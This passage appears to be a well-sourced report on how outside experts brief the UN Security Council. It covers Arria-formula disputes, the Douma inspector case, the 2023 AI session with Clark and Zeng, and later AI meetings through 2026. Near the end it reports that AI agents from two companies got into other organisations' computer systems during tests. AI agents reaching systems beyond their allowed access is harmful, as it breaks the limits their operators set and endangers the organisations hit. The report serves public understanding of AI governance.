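Russia presents these meetings as a response to what others had done. It had complained on record that many open meetings were "partisan", as Sievers and Daws noted in 2019, and both Ukraine and Lithuania had held meetings on Crimea while on the Council. According to PassBlue's *Does the UN Security Council Have an Arria-Formula Problem?*, Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, said in 2021 that Russia accepted other members' right to choose their speakers but that those members would not accept Russia's right to do the same. Russian diplomats also gave the practical reason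 that online meetings during the pandemic let them invite people who had had trouble getting American visas.

Western diplomats accuse Russia of abusing the format. Christoph Heusgen, a former German ambassador, told PassBlue that the meetings were meant for deeper discussion with civil society, often about urgent human rights questions, and that Russia was using them to spread misinformation, especially about Ukraine. Another diplomat, who was not named, described Russia's speakers as highly partial, under sanctions, or believers in conspiracy theories. PassBlue points out that Western hosts also invite guests who support their case. Spreading misinformation is a more serious charge than inviting partisan guests, but judging it requires checking what a particular speaker said.

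Diego Arria told PassBlue that after a meeting on Crimea in May 2021, Russia called a "counter" meeting. He did not think this was proper, but he expected whoever used the meetings most effectively to "win the day". Some governments have come to see the meetings mainly as a way to influence public opinion. India stopped taking part in 2003, when Pakistan tried to organise a meeting with Kashmiri dissidents, and by May 2021 it had made only two exceptions.

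### Ian Henderson and the Douma report

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria in response to what they regarded as a chemical attack by the government. A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had no mandate to identify the attacker, reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

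Ian Henderson, an engineer and OPCW inspector, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest that the rebels had staged the attack. His summary appeared online in May 2019 without the OPCW's permission, and the organisation suspended him.

Russia then made the mission's report the subject of an Arria-formula meeting on 20 January 2020. It had not announced the speakers when Security Council Report published its preview that day. Henderson spoke by video link, telling members that a Chinese diplomat had invited him and that a problem with his US visa waiver had prevented him from travelling (Henderson 2020, *Statement by Ian Henderson*). He also said he was not a whistleblower and disliked the term.

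Henderson gave a much fuller account in writing. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, who had chaired the meeting, had the account circulated as a UN document together with a summary of the meeting (Nebenzia 2020, *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General*). Henderson wrote that in the summer of 2018 managers excluded almost everyone who had been to Douma from further work on the case. The mission's team leader told him to stop his study, but he continued it with outside experts, relying on what he took to be tacit approval from the Director-General's chief of cabinet.

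The study was finished by late February 2019, but the team leader refused to accept it. Henderson left it in the OPCW's secure archive the day before the official report came out, and the chief of cabinet ordered its removal along with "all traces" of its delivery. Henderson then asked for a closed technical meeting with the three outside experts behind the official analysis to compare data and methods, but managers refused. He wrote that he had always acknowledged he could be wrong.

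Engineers can examine a disagreement about two cylinders, but speakers at the meeting in New York also made much larger claims. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW suggested that the organisation's staff had committed serious misconduct. Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, claimed to have "undisputable proof" that nobody had used chemical weapons in Douma, and Syria's ambassador alleged that the mission had falsified facts. Nebenzia listed no speaker from the OPCW's current staff, and he left Henderson's admission of possible error out of the summary.

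Twenty-two delegations spoke afterwards, and Nebenzia himself said that some of them dismissed the discussion as part of a disinformation campaign. Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that the US mission said it "categorically objects" to what it saw as an attempt to weaken the OPCW's credibility.

The OPCW had been investigating the leak since July 2019 and published its findings on 6 February 2020, seventeen days after the meeting. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to Henderson as "Inspector A". The investigators found that he had never been a member of the fact-finding mission and had played only a minor supporting role. Henderson's statement describes five deployments to sites in Douma as a team member, and the investigators agreed that he had accompanied the mission to some of them.

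More importantly, the investigators found that he had seen only part of the evidence. He did not have access to all the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments of the cylinders, and most of the mission's investigative work took place in the seven months after he stopped supporting it. The investigators also concluded that he had defied an instruction not to contact outsiders, misled the university professors who helped him, and given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. They did not find enough evidence that he had put the document online. Because they were investigating breaches of confidentiality, they did not compare his engineering with the official analysis.

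In January 2023 a separate OPCW team charged with identifying perpetrators contradicted his conclusion. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. The OPCW's Director-General briefed Council members on the report the following month (OPCW 2023).

The OPCW's treatment of its dissenters has been harder to defend. It also censured Brendan Whelan, another former inspector who disputed the official account. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded Whelan 20,000 euros, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is hostile to the inspectors' claims. Whelan (2026) accused the OPCW of a cover-up but conceded that the ruling was not an absolute win. The judges decided a disciplinary case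 and did not consider what had happened in Douma.

### Maria Lvova-Belova and the blocked webcast

On 17 March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and for Maria Lvova-Belova, Russia's commissioner for children's rights, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. On 5 April Russia convened an Arria-formula meeting at which Lvova-Belova spoke by video about the same children. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2023) quotes the concept note, in which Russia promised "objective information" about children in eastern Ukraine and its efforts to evacuate them from danger.

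Russia said that most of the children had arrived with parents or guardians and that Russian families were temporarily caring for others. A UN commission of inquiry had concluded that many of Russia's violations in Ukraine, including the forced transfer and deportation of children, were war crimes. The UN human rights office had reported that Lvova-Belova took in a boy from the Donetsk region, who later received Russian citizenship. She was therefore partly defending her own conduct. Russia's other planned speakers were two officials of the separatist authorities in Donetsk and a medical official from the city.

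One of the two officials was Daria Morozova, whom the Council had refused to hear at a formal meeting on 17 March. Members could not vote on whether to hear her this time, but they could try to limit the audience. Britain, joined by the United States, blocked the UN webcast. A British spokesperson said that Lvova-Belova should not have a UN platform to spread disinformation, according to RFE/RL's *Britain Blocks UN Webcast Of Security Council Meeting On Ukrainian Children*. Diplomats said another reason was that Russia would not confirm who was going to speak, according to Arab News' *Britain blocks UN webcast of Russian meeting on Ukraine* (2023).

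Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said her country did not generally oppose webcasts but would not give an "international podium" to someone it knew to have committed war crimes. Britain's ambassador stayed away. According to The Business Standard's *US, Britain walk out at UN on Russian wanted for war crimes*, diplomats from the United States, Britain, Albania and Malta walked out while Lvova-Belova was speaking.

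China had set a precedent on 17 March by blocking the webcast of a meeting on human rights in North Korea convened by Albania and the United States. After Britain's objection, Polyanskiy announced that Russia would block UN webcasts of "all similar meetings". On 28 April Albania, France and the United States held a competing meeting on the abduction and deportation of children, with Ukraine as a sponsor. A Council member objected to that webcast too, which Security Council Report noted was the third such objection in two months.

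The retaliation then spread to a less contentious subject. In June 2023 Malta convened a meeting on gender and counter-terrorism with Mozambique, the United States and five countries outside the Council. The UN did not webcast it, reportedly because Russia objected.

A meeting can still reach the public when its UN webcast is blocked. Albania streamed the North Korea meeting on its mission's Facebook page, the organisers of the 28 April meeting planned to use the US mission's YouTube channel, and Malta promised to share a recording. But the speakers lose the UN's channel and archive, which help make an informal meeting look official.

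It is also doubtful that one member has the right to block a webcast. Security Council Report describes requiring the consent of all fifteen members as established practice. *What determines whether or not an Arria-formula meeting will be webcast?* (Sievers and Daws, 2023) argues in reply that such a practice cannot bind a convener, because Arria-formula meetings are not a Council activity. In Sievers and Daws's view, conveners who give up a webcast do so voluntarily, perhaps to avoid a quarrel or to keep the option of blocking someone else's webcast later. The procedural argument is convincing, but it offers limited help to a speaker whose convener prefers to avoid a quarrel.

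### What a speaker can notice beforehand

In April 2021 Russia invited Lawrence Wilkerson to a meeting on protecting developing nations from political pressure in non-proliferation bodies. Wilkerson had been chief of staff to Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State who told the Council in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He prepared to talk about the independence of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, opened by holding up a picture of Powell's 2003 presentation. Wilkerson, who realized too late what kind of meeting he had joined, told PassBlue that the propaganda was "terrible" and that the participants "just wanted to throw rocks at one another". He blamed the process more than any single state.

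At a Russian-led meeting in September 2020, Theodore Postol, a professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described what he considered technical errors in an OPCW report on a 2013 attack in Syria. He said that he knew what the hosts wanted and that he told them only what he thought was correct.

Wilkerson's invitation shows that a meeting's title can be a poor guide to its purpose. The concept note is usually a better guide, especially if its questions assume the answer. For the Douma meeting, Russia proposed to discuss accountability in cases where members of fact-finding missions had been "persecuted" for doing their jobs, although whether anyone had persecuted them was part of the dispute. An expert should also ask for the full list of speakers and whether the host has invited the organisation under criticism. If the host will not name the speakers until the last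 moment, as happened in January 2020 and April 2023, a cautious expert has good reason to decline.

An expert, or a colleague with diplomatic contacts, can ask other delegations whether they will send ambassadors or junior staff, whether anyone plans to walk out or block the webcast, and whether a rival meeting is being planned. A single objection is little evidence that a meeting lacks credibility, since members have also objected to meetings on well-documented abuses. But if the governments the expert most needs to persuade plan to stay away, the meeting will probably reach only people who already agree with the host.

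### Proposals for reform

Some remedies need no new rule. A host can recruit partners from several regions, invite speakers who disagree with each other, or organise the meeting with a UN office, as Kenya did for its 2021 meeting with social media companies. None of these steps is guaranteed to work. Malta's partners for its June 2023 meeting came from Africa, the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and the Pacific, and the meeting still lost its webcast.

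Balance is also hard to achieve. At the Douma meeting, the obvious speaker to balance Henderson was one of the outside experts whose analysis he disputed, but the OPCW kept their identities secret to protect them. A UN partner brings expertise and some neutrality, but may hesitate to join a meeting that criticises a powerful member or another international organisation.

Holding more meetings in private would remove much of the incentive to perform. According to the United Nations, Karin Landgren, then the head of Security Council Report, warned in March 2024 that the format had "risked becoming tarnished" as it moved away from information given without attribution. Thompson, her successor, also recommended closed meetings. A private meeting would have suited Henderson's technical question but would not have solved the problem of confidential data.

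Written guidelines could require early notice of speakers or settle who may stop a webcast. The Council's working group on procedure has tried to agree on new guidelines for Arria-formula meetings, but the attempts never gained enough support, and Sievers and Daws did not expect a note on webcasts any time soon. The prospects were no better in August 2026, when members had still not agreed on that year's chairs for the Council's subsidiary bodies, which include the working group (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

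Stricter rules also carry a serious risk of letting governments block their critics. If speakers needed the approval of all fifteen members, Russia could have stopped the 2018 meeting on Syria, and China could have stopped the 2023 meeting on North Korea. Even a rule that speakers must be impartial would need someone to apply it, and the governments under criticism would want a say. Any rule strict enough to exclude Lvova-Belova could also exclude a witness to a massacre, and the format is useful largely because a single member can invite speakers whom other members would rather not hear.

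The dispute continued in 2026. Russia convened a meeting in February and another, on Ukraine, in July. Security Council Report expected the February speakers to criticise Western media coverage of the war in Ukraine. Before the July meeting, it expected European members to accuse Russia of misusing the format, and Russia to accuse Western countries of applying human rights standards selectively.

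Council members have also made such complaints about the Council's work in general. At the August 2026 debate on working methods, France warned against "propagandistic meetings" and "outlandish briefers", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Russia accused unnamed members of staging "propaganda shows" in open meetings, and China called for stronger oversight of civil society speakers to ensure they are objective and impartial.

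### Choosing a host when the evidence is disputed

Henderson reported that when he raised his concerns inside the OPCW, one reply was "but this would play into the Russian narrative". The reply did not answer an engineering question, but others did receive his evidence that way. The good reasons to doubt his conclusion are the material he had not seen and the investigation that ended in 2023. Several delegations had already dismissed the subject as disinformation in 2020, at a meeting hosted by an ally of the accused government.

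A dissenting expert should therefore look first for a host with no stake in the answer. Such a host may be hard to find. A researcher who disputes an American AI company's safety claims, for example, might receive the first invitation from a rival of the United States, while US allies hesitate. Accepting could be better than silence if the danger is grave and every other government has refused. In that case the expert should ask for the organisation under criticism to be invited, and send the full statement, with its uncertainties, directly to every delegation before the meeting. The expert should also establish beforehand which material they may lawfully share, because the OPCW's case against Henderson rested heavily on how he had handled its files.

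## How an outsider gets to brief a formal meeting: the AI session of July 2023

On 18 July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the Security Council on AI at a formal meeting. Britain, which hosted them, needed the Council's consent under rule 39, whereas Russia could choose the speakers for its informal Arria-formula meetings on its own. Because the meeting was formal, the two men addressed the Council itself, and their speeches entered its official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

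### Britain chooses the subject

Britain held the Council presidency in July 2023 and made a meeting on AI one of its signature events. Rishi Sunak's government was already campaigning on the subject. It had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and in June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety later that year. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence: High-level Briefing* (2023) treats the meeting as part of the same effort.

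Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, announced the meeting at a press conference on 3 July. She said that no country could manage AI alone, and gave unregulated autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons as examples of the danger, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023) called the meeting the centrepiece of the British presidency, though Woodward's stated aim was only for members to listen to experts and start a discussion.

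Britain put AI in the subtitle of an existing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", rather than proposing a new item. Sceptical members might have contested a new item, whereas the existing one was broad enough for almost any subject. The Council adopted the agenda without comment.

Members had also discussed related subjects before. In May 2021 China, with Kenya and Mexico, convened an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Members then held a virtual debate on cybersecurity in June 2021, and formal meetings on technology in peacekeeping that August and on technology and security in May 2022. China's ambassador reminded the Council in July 2023 that AI had first come to members' attention at the Arria-formula meeting, 26 months before it got a formal meeting of its own.

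### The speakers and the concept note

On 2 July Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) named Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the experts Britain was expected to bring. By 17 July Clark and Zeng had replaced them, for reasons that are not public. Both pairs had one person from a Western AI company and one who worked in China. Britain may have wanted to keep that balance, which made it harder for the United States or China to call the panel one-sided.

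A published forecast therefore lists only the expected briefers, who are not confirmed until the president reads out their names in the chamber. The change also suggests that a place can open up at short notice, which favours experts the presidency's diplomats already know.

The concept note gave the final names. *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023) asked the Secretary-General to circulate the note as a Council document, and the UN issued it on 17 July, the day before the meeting. Council members had known the subject for at least two weeks by then, but an outsider relying on the official document would have had one day to prepare.

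In the note, Britain gave roughly equal space to AI's benefits and dangers. AI could monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate and help forecast where people would flee. It could also help people carry out cyberattacks or design weapons of mass destruction, and Britain mentioned experts' warnings that more general systems, not yet developed, might endanger humanity. Britain gave members three guiding questions, about the safe development of AI, its use in the UN's own peace work, and how the Council could "better monitor and prevent the emerging risk" that AI would worsen conflicts.

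Only the question about monitoring came close to addressing how the Council should respond to a warning. It did not cover who would do the monitoring or what kind of event should prompt a meeting, and most governments answered with general principles.

### The invitation

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, opened the meeting at 10.05 a.m. After the Council adopted the agenda, he invited Clark and Zeng by name under rule 39. The official record then moves on to the next item of business, but a transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* includes the words "It is so decided," which the record omits. With those words the president announced the Council's decision, which the members had made by not objecting.

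Council members usually agree on the briefers in informal consultations before the meeting, as the international lawyer Stefan Talmon explains in *Blocking and inviting civil society briefers to the UN Security Council* (2020). The presidency often suggests the speakers, but any member may do so, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods in Hard Times* (2023). An expert whom the presidency has overlooked can therefore ask another member to suggest them.

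Clark took part by video, and a photograph in ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) shows him on a screen in the chamber. Video has since become more important for some speakers, because by January 2026 the United States had suspended entry for nationals of Iran, Myanmar, Sudan and several other countries on the Council's agenda, according to the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security's *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (January-April 2026)* (2026). But its use can be disputed, as in August 2022, when members held a procedural vote on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, could brief them by video.

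The Council had been hearing outsiders for years by 2023. In resolution 2242 (2015) it said it intended to invite civil society speakers to meetings on particular countries and themes, and in 2021 it heard a record 62 women from civil society, as Fessatidis recounts in *Protecting Participation*. Talmon counted 67 civil society speakers among the 387 people invited under rule 39 in 2019, up from 28 civil society speakers in 2015. The number depends heavily on who holds the presidency. Germany invited 29 such speakers during its presidencies in April 2019 and July 2020, including professors from Harvard and Johns Hopkins.

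### Clark on companies and testing

Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies. He began by describing the previous decade's progress. In 2013 the company DeepMind had taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong, and by 2023 developers were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated combat and to stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors. He expected companies to keep shaping the technology because they had the computers, the data and the money.

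Clark saw two dangers in the systems themselves. One was misuse, because a system that helps scientists understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. The other was unpredictability, and he compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. Users find capabilities that the developers did not anticipate, and a system may behave in harmful ways that nobody noticed before its release.

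Clark also warned of the danger of a small number of companies controlling AI. He asked members to think of AI as a form of human labour that people could buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that was becoming cheaper and more capable. Whoever sold a substitute for human labour would gain political influence. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) introduced the speech on his website by explaining that he considered safety and the concentration of power to be linked, because even if developers solved the safety problem, that concentration could make societies so unstable that the achievement meant little. He acknowledged that some people found this view controversial.

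As a remedy, he proposed evaluations, which test what a system can do, how people could misuse it and where it fails. He said the most advanced systems had no testing standards or even best practices, which made it hard for governments to hold developers to account and left companies knowing more than the officials who dealt with them. He predicted that any approach to regulation would fail if it started with grand ideas and lacked good measurements.

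Clark's warning about companies carried some weight because he helped run one. But he presented no test results for Anthropic's own systems, so the diplomats had to take his description of the dangers largely on trust, which illustrated his point that companies held the information.

Publishing the text of a speech independently, as Clark did, is a sensible precaution for future speakers because the official record can contain errors. In the text on his website, Clark says it would make sense for governments to invest in better ways of testing AI. In the official record, he says instead that existing policies rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest in the area". Clark wrote that he had changed only about 20 words while speaking, with no real change of substance, so the error may have arisen in transcription or editing. The UN accepts corrections signed by a member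 of "the delegation concerned", so a private speaker, who has no delegation, would presumably need the sponsor's help.

### Zeng on human control and extinction

Zeng gave what he called his personal view of AI as a force for good. He had studied projects that used AI for the UN's development goals and found that most dealt with education and health care, and very few with biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted governments to use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them.

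He said the AI systems available in 2023 processed information and seemed intelligent but had no real understanding, so people should not trust them as responsible agents in decision-making. He thought AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries. He also said that "AI should never, ever pretend to be human", and objected to chatbots that use phrases such as "I think" because there was no "I" in the model.

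Zeng wanted human control of weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible". A person who nominally supervises a weapon but has too much information to absorb would not meet that standard, and he specifically warned against this cognitive overload. He also said that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

Zeng then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. This was consistent with his low opinion of current systems, because his argument did not require a machine that understands what it is doing. In the near term, he said, people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploited human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what humans, life or death meant. In the long term, people had given superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) no practical reason to protect them, and a solution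 might take decades to find. He mentioned preliminary research but gave no probability or timetable.

His one concrete request was that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts could study near-term and long-term problems and support members in their decisions. He thought experts would find it easier to agree on scientific and technical points. The proposal was a direct answer to Britain's question about monitoring, but no member took it up during the meeting.

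### What the Secretary-General and the governments wanted

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken before either expert and made the most ambitious proposals. He told members that the creators of AI had themselves warned of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern the technology, inspired by the organisations for nuclear energy, civil aviation and climate science. The body would help set up and run monitoring agreed by states and supply expertise to governments, which he said had a "huge skills gap". As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board that would report by the end of 2023.

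Guterres also called on states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and to agree that humans must always control nuclear weapons. He urged the Council to show leadership, but most of his proposals were for all UN member states.

Cleverly spoke next for Britain. He said AI would affect the Council's work because it could upset the strategic balance between states, spread disinformation and help those seeking weapons of mass destruction. He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He promoted the coming summit in Britain but did not ask the Council to adopt anything.

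The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He welcomed further discussion of when and how the Council should act if governments or armed groups misused AI. The measures he described were largely voluntary, including guidelines for managing AI risks and a proposed political declaration on military uses. He also said, without naming any country, that no state should use AI to censor or repress people.

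China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said that humans must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He thought the Council could study how AI affects conflicts. But he wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions, and he accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress.

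Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, questioned whether the Council should be holding the meeting. He said the concept note gave no concrete arguments for a link between AI and international peace and security. He had put the question to an AI system, and the answer it generated was that AI could create threats through cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy still called the link "somewhat artificial" and said that the AI agreed with him, though its answer gave little support for that claim. He wanted specialists to assess the risks first, and expected their discussion to take years. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which put Russia at odds with Guterres.

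Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph and then said ChatGPT had written it. His objection was more careful. He argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology, so it was too early to treat it mainly as a security problem. He thought the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion because every UN member sits there, but he also wanted the Council to stay alert and respond to any incident involving AI. Ghana agreed that the Council should not be the only body to develop principles for AI.

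Other elected members saw a larger role for the Council. Malta said the Council should anticipate threats, Switzerland said it should monitor AI proactively, and Ecuador called the use of robots in conflict an existential challenge that the Council could not neglect. Mozambique proposed that states negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk.

Someone with an urgent warning could work with Brazil's position more easily than with Russia's. Brazil did not want the Council to write general rules for AI, but it accepted that an incident might need the Council's attention. Russia demanded years of expert study first, which would leave little room for a warning about a fast-developing danger.

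No member asked Clark or Zeng a question, and neither spoke again after his opening remarks. Woodward, who had taken over the chair from Cleverly, thanked the technical experts and closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m.

### What kind of precedent it set

The July meeting is a good precedent for letting outsiders brief the Council. A company executive and an academic briefed it on AI, and no member tried to stop them, even though Russia and Brazil doubted that the Council was the right forum. A future sponsor can cite this meeting and use the same agenda item.

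The July 2023 meeting is a much weaker precedent for calling one urgently. It took place at least 16 days after the first plan was published, and Britain must have started work before that, because the plan already included a date, a chair and two expected speakers. Britain also held the Council presidency. Another member could have demanded a meeting, but would have had less influence over the date and speakers.

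The Council adopted no decision. The meeting was meant to introduce a subject, Britain put no text forward, and Security Council Report had written on 2 July that it expected no outcome. The lack of a decision is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive Clark and Zeng were.

Neither man reported an incident or accused a particular company or government. If a speaker planned to say that a named company had lost control of a system, the company's home government would have a reason to dispute the speaker's competence or keep the meeting private, but no government had such a reason in July 2023.

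### How members object to a speaker

A member that dislikes a proposed speaker usually first complains to the president in private. The sponsor may then withdraw the name, find someone else or describe the speaker differently. If that fails, the member can object when the president proposes the invitation in the chamber, and ask for a procedural vote.

The same fifteen governments had gone through these steps four months before the AI meeting. Russia wanted Daria Morozova, the human rights ombudsperson of the separatist authorities in Donetsk, to brief a formal meeting on Ukraine on 17 March 2023. Sievers and Daws recount that several members complained beforehand to Mozambique, which held the presidency, and that members discussed whether inviting her in a personal capacity would help. In the chamber, Mozambique's representative proposed her by name, without her title, and asked whether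 anyone wished to comment.

The United States immediately requested a vote. It argued that hearing Morozova would imply recognition of illegitimate authorities, even with her title removed. Russia replied that she had first-hand knowledge of the situation and that inviting her would not imply recognition. Brazil, China, Ghana and Russia voted to invite her, eight members voted against and three abstained, leaving Russia five votes short of the nine it needed.

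The change in how Morozova was described seems to have mattered to Ghana, which said the Council should hear her personal views as a Ukrainian citizen. Ghana also tended to support the president's choice of speakers. Ecuador voted against her because Russia had first proposed her as an official. China complained that members should have settled the matter through patient consultation.

After losing, Russia said it would have to think about how it treated other members' requests under rule 39. It could have retaliated in July, when Britain proposed Clark and Zeng, but did not.

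When a meeting has only one speaker, an opponent of the briefing can object to the agenda instead of the invitation, as Russia did over Syria in March 2018. Later that year, China and Russia objected to the agenda of a meeting where the only planned speaker was the head of a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar. Sievers and Daws note that this time the agenda got the nine votes it needed and the briefing went ahead.

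Members can also let a speaker they oppose brief the Council, and then rebut the briefing. In March 2023 Western members proposed a speaker for a meeting that Russia had requested on "Russophobia". Russia did not object, but later described the briefing as "a pack of lies". This can be more sensible than forcing a vote, because a member that loses the vote can still read its proposed speaker's text aloud, as Russia did with José Bustani's in 2020. Talmon questions whether a procedural fight is worth the time when the text will enter the record anyway.

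Procedural votes are fairly rare. Security Council Report counted 153 between 1946 and 1989 but 30 between 1990 and 2022, of which 14 were about who could take part in a meeting. It also found that the choice of speakers was becoming more political. In *Working Methods Open Debate* (2024), it expected some permanent members to raise the issue at a debate on working methods in March 2024. According to the United Nations, one delegate at the debate complained about underqualified speakers and cited the musician Roger Waters, who had briefed the Council on Ukraine.

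Opponents of inviting an AI expert are more likely to question the expert's competence, as they did with Bustani, or to say that a company employee has a commercial interest. An argument about recognition, like the one over Morozova, is unlikely. The sponsor therefore needs to know before the meeting whether nine members will support the invitation. It should also give hesitant delegations the expert's qualifications, sources of funding and access to the evidence early enough for them to ask questions.

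## What AI experts have told the Council since, and how states answered

On 19 December 2023, five months after the July session, Albania and the United Arab Emirates, both about to leave the Council, convened an Arria-formula meeting on how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. The subject was much narrower than Britain's in July. Kenya had discussed some of the same issues with the social media companies in 2021, so members already knew the problem, although the technology was new.

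Between then and September 2026, Council members held three formal meetings and another Arria-formula meeting on AI. The advice from outside speakers became more specific, and the most recent speakers could point to real accidents. The United States hosted the 2024 meeting as a supporter of international work on AI, but by 2026 it was warning the Council against global governance of the technology.

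### The meetings of 2024 and 2025

Antony Blinken, then the US Secretary of State, chaired a briefing on AI on 19 December 2024 as a signature event of the US presidency of the Council. The United Nations had announced that the Secretary-General and "one or more" people from civil society would probably speak. The outside experts were Yann LeCun of New York University and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. LeCun wanted free, open-source AI models that people everywhere could build on, and Li wanted more public investment in research.

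In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked LeCun and Li, calling them professors. Both also had business interests. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its own open models, and Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs. Kariuki also praised American leadership in AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. An American delegate would have been unlikely to welcome that praise in 2026.

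Greece, France and South Korea held an informal Arria-formula meeting on "safe, inclusive, trustworthy" AI in April 2025. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair began by warning that the list of speakers was long and that the meeting had to end at six o'clock sharp. A long list of speakers leaves little time to question the experts.

During its Council presidency, South Korea then held an open debate on AI that began on 24 September 2025. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying that nuclear weapons were the UN's central concern when it was founded eighty years earlier. António Guterres told members that AI was transforming daily life and the economy at "breathtaking speed" and that responsible use could strengthen conflict prevention, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity —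 Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

The outside experts were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has warned for years about the dangers of very capable AI systems, and Yejin Choi of Stanford. Choi argued that too few companies and countries controlled AI. She favoured smaller systems that more people could use and that worked well in more languages.

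The debate's first sitting lasted just over three hours, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The United Nations' archive entry *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025) dates the second resumption to 26 September, so the debate continued into a third day. Governments took up most of that time. Experts who speak at the start of such a debate have no right to reply when delegates later comment on their advice.

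That week the General Assembly also held meetings on AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes senior officials and industry figures telling the Council and the Assembly that AI needed more international scrutiny. The United States disagreed about who should provide it, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his country rejected centralised international control of AI.

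The Council adopted no text on AI in 2025, but Slovenia issued a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December, the last day of its Council term. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the statement recognised both AI's potential for peace and the risks of irresponsible use. A joint statement needs only the consent of the states that sign it, so an expert who cannot expect a presidential statement could ask a few sympathetic members for a joint one, though it would not have the Council's authority.

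| Meeting | Convener | Outside speakers and subject | How states responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting, 19 December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Invited speakers on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Informal discussion; the format allows no decision |
| Formal briefing, 19 December 2024 | United States | LeCun on open-source models, Li on public research | Britain welcomed AI's opportunities and American leadership; no Council text |
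| Arria-formula meeting, April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Invited speakers on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI | Informal discussion; the format allows no decision |
| Open debate, 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Bengio and Choi on the dangers of AI and access to it | Wide concern about misuse; the United States rejected centralised control; no Council text |
| Formal briefing, 23 September 2026 | France | A scientist and three company heads on accidents, testing and incident reporting | Britain and France wanted common rules; the United States rejected global governance; China and Russia defended national choice |

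### France brings company heads to the Council

France held the Council presidency in September 2026 and convened a ministerial briefing on AI and international security for the 23rd, when many leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The UN's press release on the meeting is SC/16462. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report's assessment that this was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. Jack Clark and Yi Zeng had described the dangers of such AI in July 2023, but as part of a general introduction to AI.

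The French decision followed a series of accidents that summer, in which AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example by writing and running code. According to *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, recalled that both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He considered the risk serious enough for the Council, and thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

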